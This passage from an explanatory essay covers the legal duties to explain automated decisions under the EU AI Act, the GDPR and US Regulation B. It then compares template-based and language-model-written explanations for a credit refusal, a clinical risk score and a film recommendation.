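But the amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed three sections of the act until December 2, 2027, for systems listed in Annex III. One of those sections contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then and that Article 86 does not yet cover anything. An applicant could reply that Article 86 is in a chapter that the amendment did not postpone, and that it refers directly to Annex III. The amendment's preamble gives the applicant some support,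 because it justifies the delay by the lack of technical standards, guidance and national authorities, none of which a bank needs to explain a refusal.

Older systems may have a longer exemption. If a bank puts its scoring model into service before the postponed date, the amended act applies to the bank's use of it only if the model's design changes significantly on or after that date. Read literally, this exemption covers Article 86.

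The bank cannot use these arguments to avoid explaining its decisions, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a case about someone who was refused a mobile phone contract, that people must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how. Giving them a complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to tell them how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

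EU lawmakers are still negotiating changes to the GDPR and expect to agree on them in the first half of 2027, according to usd, a security consultancy.

Article 86 is broader in one respect, because it also covers decisions a person makes based on a system's output. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. A bank can prepare for both laws with a template letter that explains who made the decision, what part the score played, which facts in the record mattered most and which change reversed the result when tested.

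### How a fixed list can produce a false reason

US law is more specific about the reasons themselves. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, set out the rules in its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023). Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific, principal reasons. These reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

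The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to give the actual reason for denying credit, even when the applicant cannot see how it relates to repaying a loan, but it does not require them to explain the connection. US law therefore requires the part of the denial letter that a program can copy from a reliable record, while the background that a language model is more likely to invent is optional.

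The order of the reasons can also matter legally. Under the separate Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that bases a refusal on a credit score from a consumer report must disclose the key factors that hurt the score, usually no more than four, in order of importance. This list does not replace the reasons for the refusal itself.

Regulation B includes a sample form that lenders can use for refusals, with 23 listed reasons and one open field, according to the National Law Review's *CFPB Issues Guidance on Credit Denials by Lenders Using Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Choosing from a fixed list can produce a false explanation. In an example from the CFPB's circular, an algorithm refuses an applicant because of their profession, and the lender gives the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Profession and income may be related, but the algorithm scored the profession,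 so the stated reason is wrong. The CFPB concluded that this would probably break the law.

The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. NCLC, a consumer law center, notes that the withdrawal notice covered 67 documents and did not question their content. The rule that the circular applied is still in force because it is part of Regulation B. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* says that a lender does not meet its duty by "simply checking the closest identifiable factor" when the form does not list the actual factor. A copy that CustomsMobile, a website that tracks regulations, checked on August 24, 2026, still includes this wording.

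That check came after the latest changes to Regulation B took effect on July 21. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, the changes concern indirect discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special lending programs. The profession example is therefore no longer official guidance, but it still illustrates a current rule.

A template system can make the same mistake automatically. Suppose the bank has no frame for loan length, and its program picks the one about insufficient income as the closest match for the constructed applicant, whose record does not include income. The sentence would be grammatical, and a lawyer would have approved its wording, but it would be as false as a reason invented by a language model. The program should therefore stop when no frame fits.

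### A credit refusal

An applicant who gets a false reason can't easily tell that it's false, and may waste months fixing the wrong problem or fail to challenge a mistake. That risk favors a template, and so does the fact that the bank has a record and chooses which questions a mailed letter answers.

The program should take the reasons from the record, and the letter should suggest a shorter term only after the bank has rerun the model with that term. If applicants can ask questions online, a language model can interpret the questions and a program can run the analysis. A checked narrative would be worth the extra risk only if applicants understood it better than a well-edited template.

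Before using the system, the bank should check the data labels and test the program on records with known answers. The test records should include one with a surprising sign, one with a missing value and one for a refusal in which the main features were all favorable. Once the system is running, a program can compare every letter with its record, and staff can read a sample to look for misleading wording.

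The bank gives up letters that respond to a person's circumstances, such as a new job that starts next month, so staff have to handle questions about those circumstances. If the bank has no approved explanation of why a long loan is risky, the letter may also leave that out.

The template is too rigid if staff keep receiving cases that no frame fits, or if applicants cannot tell from their letters what raised their risk. The system has too much freedom if staff find reasons in the letters that are missing from the records. The tests behind the advice are faulty if applicants follow it exactly, nothing else changes, and the bank still refuses them.

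### A clinical risk score read by a doctor

Suppose a hospital's model estimates that a patient has a 30% risk of returning within a month, and a doctor has to decide whether to delay the discharge. The doctor can compare the model's inputs with the patient's chart to spot an old blood test or a missing diagnosis, but can't tell from the chart how the model used those inputs.

A false reason could lead the doctor to trust a bad score or overlook a good one. A true reason can also be dangerous if the doctor mistakes it for medical advice. For example, a drug may raise the predicted risk only because doctors prescribe it to sicker patients, and stopping it could harm the patient.

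A fixed panel suits this case. It should first warn about missing, outdated or unusual inputs, then show the score and the inputs that contributed most, including whether each raised or lowered it. Doctors will have varied questions, such as what the risk would be with a normal blood test, so a language model can translate each question into a command that reruns the predictor. Any medical background should come from approved guidelines and appear separately from the predictor's reasons.

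A program can check the panel against the record, and clinicians can review the guideline passages. The more important check is a trial in which doctors judge past cases with and without the explanation, including cases where the score was wrong. In the income and student experiment described earlier, neutral explanations made people follow predictions more often without making them more accurate, and a hospital should find out whether its doctors respond the same way.

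The hospital gives up a fluent account that connects the score to the patient's history. The doctor has to make that connection instead, which takes time but keeps the medical judgment separate from the model's output. If doctors in the trial accept more wrong scores with the panel than without it, the design is harmful. If they stop using the panel and paste patients' notes into a general chatbot, it is probably too limited.

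The legal duties to explain may be weaker for software that predicts a patient's risk than for software that assesses loan applicants, even though a mistake could do more harm. Such software often counts as a medical device, and the European Union lists its rules for those devices in Annex I of the AI Act. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, so it would apply only if the software also had a use listed there, such as emergency triage. The GDPR's right to information about automated decisions may also not apply when a doctor makes the final decision.

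### A film recommendation

A viewer who gets a bad recommendation loses little and can stop watching. None of the laws above requires a film service to give a reason, so the service can let a language model write most of the text. Viewers may notice if the text gets the plot wrong or mentions a genre they never watch, but they cannot tell whether the recommender used their tastes.

The service can therefore let a language model write the film's description from its catalog entry and adapt the length and tone to the viewer. The reason for the recommendation should instead come from the recommender's log through a short template, such as "Popular this week" or "Recommended because you watched {film}". Before using the second template, the service should run the deletion test described earlier to check that the watched film affected the recommendation. If the log contains no reason, the service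 can show only the description.

A program can compare names, dates and genres with the catalog and reject personal reasons that are not in the log. Checking a sample of plot descriptions is probably enough, since an occasional error in them does little harm.

The service gives up flattering reasons that make a popular film seem chosen for the viewer. This may lower its ratings, as the earlier test of recommender explanations found, because the true reason for recommending a popular film is dull. The service can tell that the text has too much freedom if more viewers start the recommended films but more also quit early, or if viewers report that the text describes tastes they don't have. If viewers never read the descriptions and choose equally well without them, the service can save money by using the catalog's text.
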